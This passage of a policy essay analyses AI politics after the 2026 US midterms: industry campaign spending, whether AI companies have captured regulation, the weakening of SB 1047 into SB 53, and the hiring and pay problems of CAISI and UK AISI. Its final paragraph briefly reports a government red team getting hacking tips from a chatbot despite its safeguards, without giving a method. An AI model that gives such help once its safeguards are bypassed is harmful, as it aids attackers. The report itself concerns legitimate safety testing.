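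The national swing to the Democrats also makes individual results hard to interpret. The party won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. CBS News (2026) called the election a referendum on Trump, and its exit poll showed voters unhappy about prices, tariffs, immigration enforcement and military action against Iran. A Democrat who criticised data centres might therefore have won without mentioning them.

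Party often mattered more than a candidate's position on AI. Stan reported that most Republicans in the closest races lost, whether their financial backing came from Leading the Future or Public First. CBS News found that most Republican voters opposed a data centre in their own area but still voted mainly for Republicans. Their opposition was strong enough, however, to pass a local measure.

Some contests fit the view that AI helped decide them. In Ohio, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called the sitting Republican senator, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him by about five points in a state Trump had carried three times. All the data-centre restrictions on Ohio's ballots also passed. But Keith Durkin, who directs Ohio Northern University's institute for civics and public policy, warned against drawing too direct a conclusion from these results, according to FOX 2 Detroit's *How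 data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026).

The results may still change what legislators do. Legislators have to guess why they won, and a member who believes voters punished friends of the AI industry will act on that belief even if the economy was the real cause. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden who now works for the progressive group Groundwork Collective, expected members to fear voters on this issue more than pro-AI spending. Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who wrote AI laws in California and Colorado, also won seats in the House. Wilson thought a diffuse interest needs political entrepreneurs like them.

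### Who paid for the public's side

Public First helped both men, and much of its support came from a frontier developer and its chief executive. This fits Olson's theory that a large member of a group may gain enough from a shared benefit to pay for it alone, while smaller members free-ride. Matching Anthropic's contribution of about $40 million to Public First Action would have taken $10 each from four million citizens.

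Anthropic gave its money on the condition that it not be spent on elections. The gift can still help campaigns indirectly, because a non-profit with $40 million for advertising and lobbying can use other donors' money for campaigns. Amodei's own $1 million had no such restriction, as far as the reporting shows.

Anthropic may sincerely want stricter rules, and its money gave supporters of such rules a chance of matching Leading the Future. But such a large sponsor can influence which rules a campaign asks for. Anthropic might prefer testing requirements that it already meets, and it needs data centres as much as its rivals do. NDTV Profit describes both networks as "unabashed promoters of AI", and neither would have supported a citizen who wanted to halt data-centre construction.

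Some groups took a harder line with much less money. Guardrails Alliance, which opposes candidates backed by the AI industry, spent more than $1 million against Jimmy Gomez, a California congressman, and $300,000 to support Angela Gonzalez-Torres, who defeated him. Her victory makes it worth asking whether a campaign without a developer's help could work nationally, though one victory does not show that it could.

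### Congress after the election

The new Congress was not due to meet until January 2027, so by early December its members had mostly made promises. Ed Markey, a Democratic senator, said they would need to "plant new forests" to print all the subpoenas. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats and outside groups wanted to investigate how AI companies disclosed safety incidents. They also wanted to investigate Nvidia's chip exports to China, after a scandal over the company's chief executive. The scandal dominated November and could take up much of the time for other inquiries.

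More than two dozen sitting House members, from both parties, had joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which planned to help write bills and assess the causes of serious AI failures. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, was rewriting a bill on frontier AI and might proceed without her Republican co-author. Any such bill would still need Trump's signature, or enough votes to override his veto, to become law.

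The outgoing Senate acted faster on electricity. On 9 November it voted 73 to 25 to advance a permitting bill that includes protections for customers who might otherwise pay for data centres' power, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Senators had introduced the bill in September, so the election did not prompt it, though it may have made them less willing to vote against it. Culpepper's theory would predict this contrast, since voters notice their electricity bills more readily than the rules for testing a model.

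Democrats had also begun to argue about which committee would oversee AI. A single panel could build specialist staff and would give the public one group of legislators to hold responsible. But it would take hearings, publicity and influence from the chairs of existing committees. Hakeem Jeffries, who was expected to become Speaker of the House, had declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. In November Semafor reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

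The existing chairs have a reasonable case, because select panels often lack the power to write legislation and AI affects matters that several committees already understand, from banking to defence. The public can't easily tell whether a chair who makes this case is protecting good lawmaking or his own position. Chris Van Hollen, who supported a joint committee with the House, challenged Chuck Schumer for the Senate Democratic leadership and lost on 1 December. Schumer had not said whether he wanted such a committee.

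## Has industry captured AI policy?

An industry that does badly in elections can still influence the laws and official decisions that follow. Critics of the AI companies say this has already happened, but they need a standard of proof, because the same law can look like evidence of capture to someone who wanted a stricter one and reasonable to someone who didn't.

### What would count as proof

Accusations of regulatory capture multiplied after the financial crisis of 2007–2009, usually with little evidence behind them. In response, Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, proposed that anyone alleging capture should provide:

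1. an account of the public interest that is specific enough for someone to show it to be wrong;
2. evidence that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. evidence that the industry acted to bring about the shift, and that its efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

An industry's support for a rule does not by itself prove capture. In 1992 the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large textile companies had stopped asking for changes to federal limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He concluded that they now valued the limits as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss point out that the rule might have survived for other reasons, such as inertia, public support or the difficulty of changing American law. Almost any regulation leaves some companies better off than others, so a researcher can nearly always find companies that benefit.

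Even a document that seems to prove capture may be weak evidence of it. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new Interstate Commerce Commission. He expected it to satisfy the public's demand for supervision while gradually adopting the railways' point of view. His letter records only what one interested observer predicted, though scholars have often quoted it as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss came closest to a proven American case with the Civil Aeronautics Board, one of Stigler's examples, but even there they thought the evidence about the airlines' role was incomplete.

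They admit that such a demanding standard may miss real cases. Much of the lobbying on AI is private, so a failure to prove capture is only weak evidence that none occurred.

The public interest is also hard to define. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested the laws Congress has passed as one possible measure. By that measure, capture means that industry has pulled policy away from the purpose of those laws. This would work for a drug regulator with a detailed statute, but it is less helpful for CAISI, which had no statute of its own in mid-2026. It also can't detect a company's influence on the laws themselves.

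### How much capture, and in which direction

Suppose a well-designed testing law would be worth $10 billion a year to the public, and lobbying reduces its value to $6 billion. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture, because the public is still better off than it would be without the law. If lobbying had turned the law into a licensing scheme that did $2 billion more harm than good, the capture would be strong. A weakly captured law needs repair, while a strongly captured one may need to be repealed or replaced. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter suspect that most, and perhaps all, regulation is weakly captured, but that strong capture is far less common.

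Stigler described companies obtaining rules that keep competitors out, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. They think recent cases more often involve "corrosive" capture, in which companies get rules weakened or left unenforced. Federal preemption of state laws can serve this purpose. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not apply to the banks they supervised. President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws has a similar aim, but whether it counts as capture depends on how much the industry was responsible for it.

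The distinction weakens Dickinson's argument that laws written specifically for AI invite capture. If the largest companies mainly want fewer rules, a legislature that follows his advice gives them what they lobbied for.

### What 17 experts reported

In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) asked people close to policymaking how the industry influences it. Of the 17 interviews, held in January and February 2024, two were with a current and a former congressional staffer, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. The table shows the channels of influence that interviewees named most often.

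| Channel | Interviews | What the industry does |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steers which problems and solutions policymakers discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbies, holds private meetings and hosts events |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funds or promotes researchers who then influence policymakers |
| Information management | 9 | Chooses which facts policymakers see |

The published abstract of *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* adds two channels that each came up in seven interviews: the high status policymakers give technical experts and famous executives, and influence over the media.

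Most interviewees feared corrosive capture, which would leave AI with weak rules or none. They mentioned companies' efforts to soften the EU AI Act by widening its exemption for open-source models and raising the computing threshold at which a model counts as advanced. Others worried that regulation would stress some goals at the expense of others.

Only three people discussed using regulation to limit competition. One thought regulatory barriers to entry hardly mattered when training a model could cost a billion dollars anyway. Another said developers had not yet found a profitable business to protect, a reason that has weakened as their revenues have grown. The third, a former congressional staffer, said a large company may want the law to require what it already does, because this costs it little and forces its rivals to match it.

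Most interviewees did not think the industry had already captured American AI policy. Wei and colleagues also warned against declaring policy captured while the main debates were still going on. They considered some industry participation desirable because regulators need technical knowledge.

The interviews are better evidence of how companies try to influence policy than of whether they succeed. The interviewers showed each expert a list of channels and asked which mattered most, so the counts show how many experts considered a channel important, not how often companies used it or whether it changed a decision. The sample was small, and the researchers found some participants through people they knew. They contacted nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose models, so the interviews left out the people best placed to explain the companies' intentions.

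The experts also disagreed about what the public interest was. In 15 of the 17 interviews they said regulation should prevent harm, but altogether they named 14 goals, including innovation, competitiveness and community empowerment. An expert who puts safety first may therefore see a weak law as a sign of capture, even though someone who puts innovation first may consider it a success.

Public records confirm that the industry was active. Wei and colleagues cite a count by the campaign group Public Citizen in which industry organisations had hired 85 percent of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. One interviewee said that industry accounted for 77 percent of the meetings on AI that senior members of the European Commission registered that year. Such unequal access gives companies more chances to persuade officials, but these figures do not show which decisions would have been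 different without it.

### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) gives a more alarming account. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and used these and earlier research to list 27 "mechanisms" of capture. These include lobbying, political donations, retaliation against whistleblowers, exaggerated claims about technology and disregard for existing laws.

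The researchers then looked for these mechanisms in 100 news articles. They drew 25 at random from the articles the experts had collected. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which covered three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the EU AI Act. They found 249 instances across 89 of the articles. The most common kinds were attempts to influence public debate and ways of evading the law. Nearly half of the 100 articles also contained an argument that could justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

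The total of 249 does not mean the industry captured policy 249 times. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how much capture there was or what caused it. Many items on their list describe what a company did rather than what happened to policy. A company that breaks copyright law or exaggerates what its product can do may deserve punishment, but by Carpenter and Moss's standard it has captured policy only if it also causes a change in the rules or in how officials enforce them.

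The results also depended heavily on who chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles the experts collected but in only 3 percent of the Reuters reports. The experts had chosen articles about regulation and capture, while a news agency's report on a summit may not mention who lobbied whom. The figures therefore measure what journalists reported and researchers selected, not how common lobbying was.

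Labelling the articles also required a lot of judgment. Two researchers labelled each one separately, and at first they chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. They had at least one in common for another 44 and none for the other 35. They then discussed their differences and dropped any label they could not agree on. This made the final list more careful than the first, but a different pair of researchers might well have produced a different total.

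Birhane and colleagues nevertheless conclude that policymakers should treat the industry's influence as an emergency. Their count alone cannot support so strong a conclusion, but the study also cites documents obtained by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying. According to the group, technology companies used years of direct pressure, covert groups and experts paid by the industry to weaken the safety obligations in EU rules. Documents like these can help show causation, because an investigator can compare what a company asked for with the next draft of the law.

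### Who gives regulators evidence

A company might also gain control of a regulator by giving it too much information. In 2010 the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called this information capture. Agencies must consider what they receive during notice and comment, so a wealthy company can fill officials' time with more technical material than poorer groups can produce. If officials have 600 hours to read comments and read ten pages an hour, a company that sends 5,000 pages would take up 500 of those hours, while a consumer group that sends 50 pages would take up five.

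Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of industry capture in 40 federal dockets related to AI (*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, 2026). A docket is the public file in which an agency publishes a proposed rule or a request for information and collects the replies. The researchers used a language model to find the citations in 2,664 comments, then compared how many sources different kinds of commenter cited in comments of equal length.

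| Commenter | Sources cited, relative to a business comment of equal length |
|---|---|
| University | 2.40 |
| Civil society organisation | 2.32 |
| Government body | 2.15 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 |
| Business | 1.00 |
| Individual | 0.62 |

In public comments, universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which relied mainly on websites. If companies were using comments to overwhelm regulators with technical literature, their comments would probably contain more of it than other people's. Tran and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. They also thought the result fit poorly with the industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

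The industry may submit some of its evidence through trade associations, which cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual businesses. Tran and colleagues suggest that companies describe their own experience and leave the legal argument to their associations.

The risk may also come from particular organisations more than from business as a whole. Just 38 commenters made 55 percent of the citations to a commenter's own work. Only ten of them were businesses, while thirteen were civil society organisations, nine were universities and six were trade associations.

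The study is a weaker test of Wagner's theory than it appears. Comparing comments of equal length shows how many sources each page contains, but the number of pages can itself overwhelm a regulator. Businesses submitted 709 of the comments, more than any other group. Tran and colleagues also left out additional attachments, such as reports and research papers, which could hold much of the technical material. A developer describing tests of its own unreleased model may have nothing public to cite, even though regulators can't get this information elsewhere.

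Most members of the public who wrote in are also missing from the results. Of the 13,698 comments originally collected, Tran and colleagues excluded 10,452 for being shorter than two pages, since earlier research had found that short comments rarely contain much evidence. Individuals wrote at least 8,327 of the excluded comments, so the study shows little about how ordinary citizens take part.

It also leaves open whether the comments made any difference. Many of the dockets have not yet led to a regulation, so the researchers could not compare the comments with final rules. They cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Other research they cite found that businesses have a disproportionate influence on final rules.

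The study does not cover lobbying or testimony to Congress, where Tran and colleagues say the industry has an enormous advantage. A company that expects to persuade officials in a meeting has less reason to document its case in a public comment. Thin comments from business could therefore come from a weak industry or from a strong one that uses other channels.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's attempts to regulate frontier AI make it possible to compare what companies asked for with what legislators did. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill by Scott Wiener, then a state senator. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. A year later he signed SB 53, a milder bill also by Wiener.

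| Subject | SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | SB 53, as signed in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No equivalent ban |
| Shutdown | The developer must be able to shut a model down fully | No such duty |
| Outside checks | A yearly independent audit from 2026 | No audit, but large developers must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Safety plan | Write it, follow it and publish a redacted copy | Large developers must write it, follow it and publish it |
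| Serious incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fines | A share of the cost of the computing used in training, up to 10 percent for a first violation | $1 million per violation |

Applying Carpenter and Moss's test first requires defining the public interest. One reasonable account is that the public benefits when the law requires developers to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties and lets an independent party check that they have. This account would be wrong if, for example, such duties drove developers out of the state without making anyone safer.

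On this account, policy shifted away from the public interest between the two bills. But SB 1047 never became law, and SB 53 gave Californians new protections. It also requires large developers to send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. This is weak capture at most, because the public is probably better off with SB 53 than with no law.

The clearest evidence of industry influence dates from before the veto. In July 2024 Anthropic asked Wiener to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models from his bill and to limit the attorney general's power to sue developers before any harm had occurred. In August he removed the agency and narrowed that power, saying that the changes addressed the main concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Whether this was capture depends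 on whether the changes harmed the public. They probably did if a lawsuit after a mass-casualty attack comes too late, but the agency might also have been slow or incompetent.

The cause of the veto is less clear. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz all opposed SB 1047, and OpenAI argued that Congress should set the rules instead. Nancy Pelosi, several other Democratic members of Congress and some academics also opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, supported it.

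Newsom said that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. This cannot be the whole explanation, because SB 53 also applies only to models trained with very large amounts of computing power and reserves its heaviest duties for companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

Expert advice is a plausible alternative explanation for the milder law. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts to recommend an approach. Their June 2025 report favoured transparency, whistleblower protection and incident reporting, all of which are in SB 53. But one of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed SB 1047 and founded a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz helped to fund. This does not show that the investment influenced her opinion, and her co-leaders signed the same report.

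Newsom may also have wanted to protect California's economy without anyone asking him to. In his veto message, he noted that the state was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture requires the industry to act, so it would not cover a governor who gave way merely because his state depended on the industry. In practice, that motive is hard to separate from industry pressure, because OpenAI had warned that the bill could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California.

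Expert advice explains less well why SB 53 lost its independent audits. The June 2025 report supported outside evaluation of models, and in July the bill still required yearly audits from 2030. The legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill in September. Trade groups opposed SB 53, but Wiener also had reason to avoid a second veto, and either could explain the change. California returned to the idea of independent audits in 2026 with the voluntary scheme in SB 813.

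Most of SB 53's duties do not apply to start-ups, so it does not look like a law designed to keep out competitors. It fits the former congressional staffer's prediction better. Several leading developers already published safety plans, so requiring them changed little for those companies but bound rivals that had done less. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed, but that does not prove capture, because the law may also benefit the public. Messages between companies, legislators and the governor's office from the summer of 2025 would be better evidence, especially if they showed who asked for the audits to be removed.

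## Can regulators hire people who understand the systems?

An independent audit protects the public only if someone in government can tell a good audit from a bad one. Few people have that skill, and frontier developers pay them far more than governments do.

### Staff, budgets and pay

UK AISI has over 100 technical staff, according to the 2025–26 annual report of DSIT, the British department that then ran it. Those below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star.

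CAISI pays almost the same as UK AISI. In December 2025, NIST's *Apply on USAJobs* listed a CAISI job for an AI research scientist at $120,579 to $195,200 a year. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported in July 2026 that UK AISI had more than three times as many staff, which would leave CAISI with a few dozen.

CAISI also has much less money than UK AISI. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it did in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the total at about $15 million by including half of a two-year loan from a government technology fund. Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, while ABC News says about eight times. The two outlets probably started from different figures for CAISI, since both ratios put the British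 budget at roughly $80 million to $90 million a year.

The European Commission said in 2024 that the EU AI Office would employ more than 140 people. That total included lawyers, economists and administrators as well as technology specialists, so the number who can test a frontier model is smaller. The office pays its staff on the EU institutions' standard pay scales.

Developers' pay is harder to establish because so much of it comes as shares. California law requires employers to state a salary range in job advertisements, but not the value of any equity. In 2025 Anthropic commonly advertised salaries of more than $300,000 for research engineers. That December, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's stock-based pay for the year averaged about $1.5 million per employee. Leading researchers may receive more than this average and new recruits less, and shares can lose value.

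Employees of AI developers can also gain a great deal from owning shares, and no civil service offers anything similar. According to The Star, Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was approaching $900 billion in May 2026. Ignoring dilution from new shares, a stake worth $10,000 at the first valuation would be worth about $2.25 million at the second.

### What 100 specialists would cost

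IFP estimates that each technical specialist at CAISI costs about $350,000 a year, including a $195,200 salary and overheads. The table shows what it would cost to employ 100 of them and then match a developer's pay. It uses a round figure of $400,000 for the developer's salary and OpenAI's average for the equity.

| Yearly cost | Per specialist | For 100 specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Federal salary and overheads | $350,000 | $35 million |
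| Closing the gap in salary | $204,800 | $20.5 million |
| Matching the equity | $1.5 million | $150 million |
| Total | $2.05 million | $205.5 million |

Closing the whole pay gap would cost $170.5 million a year, 17 times CAISI's 2026 appropriation. Almost nine tenths of the gap is equity. With $100 million a year, CAISI could pay the 100 specialists developers' salaries and have about $44 million left for computing and other staff, but it could not also replace their equity.

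Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would authorise $100 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. Other proposals are for much smaller sums.

| Yearly funding for CAISI | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
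| 2026 appropriation | $10 million | Enacted |
| Obernolte's bill to put CAISI into law (H.R. 9363) | $20 million | Approved by the House Science Committee in June 2026 |
| President's request for 2027 | $28 million | Before Congress in June 2026 |
| IFP's "equipped" CAISI | $84 million | A think tank's estimate |
| Great American AI Act | $100 million | Discussion draft |

Obernolte told a hearing in July that CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. He had offered an amendment to raise the funding in his bill to that level but withdrew it, saying nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. Transformer gives another reason for the withdrawal, a House rule that stops bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, which was then $20 million for CAISI. Even if Congress authorised more, it would have to appropriate the money each year.

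The president's budget request would have raised CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million while cutting NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole from $843.9 million to $729.2 million (Gates and Szakal, *NIST Budget Update*, 2026). IFP suggests that NIST could move money to CAISI from its other work, but the cut would leave it less money to move.

IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million to do everything the administration's 2025 AI Action Plan assigns to it, and thinks $26 million would pay for basic tests and standards. IFP wants a larger CAISI, so its estimate is not neutral, but it did consult leading evaluation organisations and compare its staffing figures with UK AISI's.

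### What an untrained overseer misses

An agency that can't check a developer's claim has to accept or reject it without good grounds. A developer might report, for example, that its new model failed most of the tasks involved in making a pathogen. The model may be unable to do them, or the developer's staff may not have tried hard enough to make it succeed. IFP explains that finding the limit of a model's abilities takes experiments with the software around it. Evaluators must also read hundreds of pages of the model's reasoning to see whether it failed because a question was flawed. A regulator who has never done this work may not know what to ask the developer.

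The pay gap also affects officials who do understand the systems. In the collusion model, a future job is one of the favours a developer can offer for an official's silence. That job would be very tempting because, on the figures above, it would pay nearly ten times as much.

Shares from an earlier job create a separate conflict of interest, because an official who keeps them stands to gain if the company does well. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded UK AISI and now chairs it, had invested early in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. He called selling an "expensive" choice but the right one.

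Some people who leave a developer have no shares to sell. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, warning that AI could kill everyone. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that employees received no shares until they had stayed six months, so he no longer had anything to gain from a higher company valuation. A specialist who had spent several years at a developer would be more useful to a regulator but would probably have more shares to sell.

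### Officials who want to learn

Governments do recruit capable people without matching private pay. In *Slackers and Zealots* (2007), Gailmard and Patty divide officials into "zealots", who care about policy, and "slackers", who do not. In their model, only zealots with discretion master a difficult subject.

Suppose mastering AI testing takes effort that an official values at $50,000. She is a zealot, and a better decision about a dangerous model would be worth $200,000 to her. If her judgement has a 50 percent chance of determining the decision, she can expect $100,000 of value from learning, so she learns. If the chance is only 10 percent, she can expect $20,000 and doesn't. A slacker would gain nothing from a better decision, so he wouldn't learn however much discretion he had. An official who may soon be dismissed also has less reason to spend years mastering a subject.

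UK AISI's recruitment fits this theory. According to The Star, many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies for what some of them called a government "tour of duty". Its researchers can also publish much of their work and influence other parts of the British government.

CAISI has less to offer a zealot, who wants to influence policy. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026), addressed to two White House officials in June, cites reports that the centre had received orders to stop publishing its test findings. Transformer reported that CAISI played only a minor part in the administration's decision to put export controls on two Anthropic models, though it seems to have tested one of them days earlier. On Gailmard and Patty's account, a higher salary would not make up for this lack of influence, because the experts they describe learn in order to influence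 decisions.

Their model assumes that expertise is useful only inside government. Much of what an AI tester learns is also useful to developers, so even a slacker might study hard to get a better job with one of them. Whether the public gains from his effort depends on how he behaves while he is still an official.

### Two accounts of the revolving door

Officials who hope to join the companies they regulate may go easy on them to win a job. They may also be strict, because a tough investigation shows how well they understand the industry and its rules. Researchers have found evidence of both.

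*From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, reports that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners make many decisions about different firms' applications, so the researchers could compare how they treated a future employer with how they treated everyone else. Much of the leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them, and it was strongest in years when firms were recruiting. Later inventors also cited the resulting patents less often, which suggests that the examiners had approved weaker applications.

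Studies of financial regulators are more encouraging. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014), David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used a large collection of CVs to trace the careers of federal and state banking regulators. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense than when it was weak, the opposite of what one would expect if banks were rewarding lenient officials with jobs. The researchers thought this fitted a "schooling" account, in which banks pay for knowledge of complicated rules. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2017) found that financial firms took less risk after hiring former regulators, which is consistent with firms hiring them for their expertise.

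Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues (2015) studied how 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American regulator of financial markets, handled 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. The results mostly supported the view that lawyers who hoped to move to private jobs enforced the law more aggressively, but lawyers based in Washington showed some signs of leniency.

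These findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. The banking study shows when officials changed jobs, but not how they had treated their future employers. Shive and Forster examined what companies did after hiring an official, who might still have been lenient towards them beforehand. The patent study provides the most direct evidence of favours, though examining patents is very different from testing AI models.

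Hardly anyone notices if a patent examiner is generous with one application among thousands, whereas the Commission's lawyers win or lose in open court and can build a reputation there. An AI tester who publishes her findings can also impress employers by discovering what others missed. If her agency forbids publication, the developer may be the only possible employer that knows what she found, and being strict will help her career less. The reported order to CAISI may therefore have made its testers more tempted to be lenient, although nobody has shown that they gave in.

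Researchers would struggle to find out whether regulators can hire people who understand the systems. Unlike patent examiners, a few dozen testers who examine models from a handful of companies don't make enough decisions to reveal a pattern.

### The removal of Collin Burns

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. He had reportedly given up equity in Anthropic to take the job. Transformer reported that the White House removed him four days after he started. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Washington Post said the White House did so after realising that he had worked for Anthropic.

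A Commerce Department official gave a milder account in The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026), thanking Burns for his willingness to serve and saying the department had decided to move in a different direction before he had finished the formalities of joining. The department appointed Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term.

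A director who comes from a company he will have to test gives good reason to worry, because he may trust his old colleagues too readily or hope to return to them. But Transformer attributed Burns's removal partly to the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, which is a different concern. A general rule against appointing recent employees of developers would have excluded him before he gave anything up, and would have applied equally to someone from Google or xAI.

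The case shows a danger that politicians may choose or dismiss testers according to which companies they like. It does not look like regulatory capture, since the reports blame the White House and not a rival developer. An expert thinking of leaving a developer for CAISI now has to consider whether her old employer might fall out with the president.

Britain has also hired from the industry. The UK's AI Security Institute says that its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and that other senior staff have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Leung also advises the prime minister on AI.

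In July 2026 a minister said UK AISI, which tests AI systems, would become part of the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, Computer Weekly reported. This could give its findings more weight but might also make them harder for Parliament to examine. In September the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that it had asked for a meeting almost two months earlier and received no confirmation until that week.

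Fall resigned from CAISI in July. At the end of September, NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* listed six teams, including those for cyber and biological risks. None was hiring, so higher salaries could not have brought specialists into those teams at that time.

### What a statute could protect

In January 2026 Obernolte argued for putting CAISI into law to stop each new administration from setting up "a brand-new agency", as MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI* reported. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, supported the idea but wanted the centre to focus on standards. Four senators from both parties introduced their own bill in February.

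A permanent agency can offer longer careers, which in Gailmard and Patty's theory gives officials more reason to become experts. But a law that only listed CAISI's tasks would not have saved Burns's job. Protecting directors would take measures such as a fixed term and limits on the grounds for dismissal, though American presidents have wide constitutional power over executive branch officials.

Obernolte's bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST. According to Transformer, some legislators have considered moving it to the Energy, State or Defense Department, because the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth can conflict with safety. The Energy Department already has national security resources and supercomputing agreements with AI companies. Moving CAISI might help it get computing power and secure facilities, but it would not necessarily reduce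 the White House's control.

### The cost of each remedy

The most direct way to recruit specialists is to pay them above the ordinary civil service scale. UK AISI does this with an allowance for technical talent. A 2025 advertisement reproduced in IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* offered a top package of £145,000, made up of a £68,770 base salary and a £76,230 allowance. Paying that allowance to 100 people would cost about £7.6 million a year. This is affordable, but other officials with equally scarce skills may resent the allowance, and the package still includes no shares.

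IFP says that NIST can already use special hiring powers to pay senior researchers above the usual federal pay cap. A bipartisan Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would widen the government's authority to hire technical AI experts, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*.

Specialists sacrifice less if they join an agency on secondment or for another short appointment. Kratsios told the House Science Committee that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", because they could easily earn more elsewhere. But turnover makes training expensive. If specialists stay for two years and need six months to learn the job, the agency spends a quarter of their salaries on training. People who intend to return to a developer also have a strong reason not to offend it. Temporary staff from universities have less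 of a conflict of interest. The Senate bill would require audits of temporary fellows.

Governments can limit the conflict with cooling-off periods. American law bars senior officials from lobbying their former agency for a year after they leave, but it generally lets them work for a company they have regulated. On the figures used earlier, a complete one-year ban on joining a developer could cost a specialist $1.9 million in salary and equity. The agency could keep paying her federal salary during that year. If 20 of its 100 specialists left each year, this would cost the agency about $3.9 million, a small expense that would cover only a small part of what the specialists could lose.

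A ban would put off some good candidates. But it would matter least to people who have no plans to join a developer, and they also have the least reason to be lenient with one. If an agency can attract enough people strongly committed to its mission, the loss might be worth accepting.

Outside contractors can start quickly and charge market rates for a few months' work. IFP's budget for CAISI sets aside 10 percent of staff costs and overheads for contracts and grants. But contractors may also work for developers, and they take what they learn with them when they leave. The agency still needs its own experts to choose contractors and judge their results.

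IFP also supports a proposed NIST Foundation, through which companies and philanthropies could pay for fellowships and joint projects. This would save taxpayers some money, but a developer that funded the testers' training could threaten to withdraw the funding. AI Now raised a similar worry about the FDA's dependence on company fees.

### Enough expertise to check

Regulators may not need to match developers' expertise, because checking particular claims about a model doesn't require building a better one. They can also concentrate on the claims that matter most to public safety. IFP would assign few of CAISI's staff to testing general abilities because the industry already does this well. It expects the centre to work with other agencies on chemical, biological and nuclear risks, where government specialists have classified knowledge that most developers lack.

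Some of this work depends more on having a small team than on paying high salaries. The Star reported that UK AISI's red team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot despite its safeguards. One such success disproves a claim that the safeguards are secure, even if the developer has many more researchers and pays them ten times as much.

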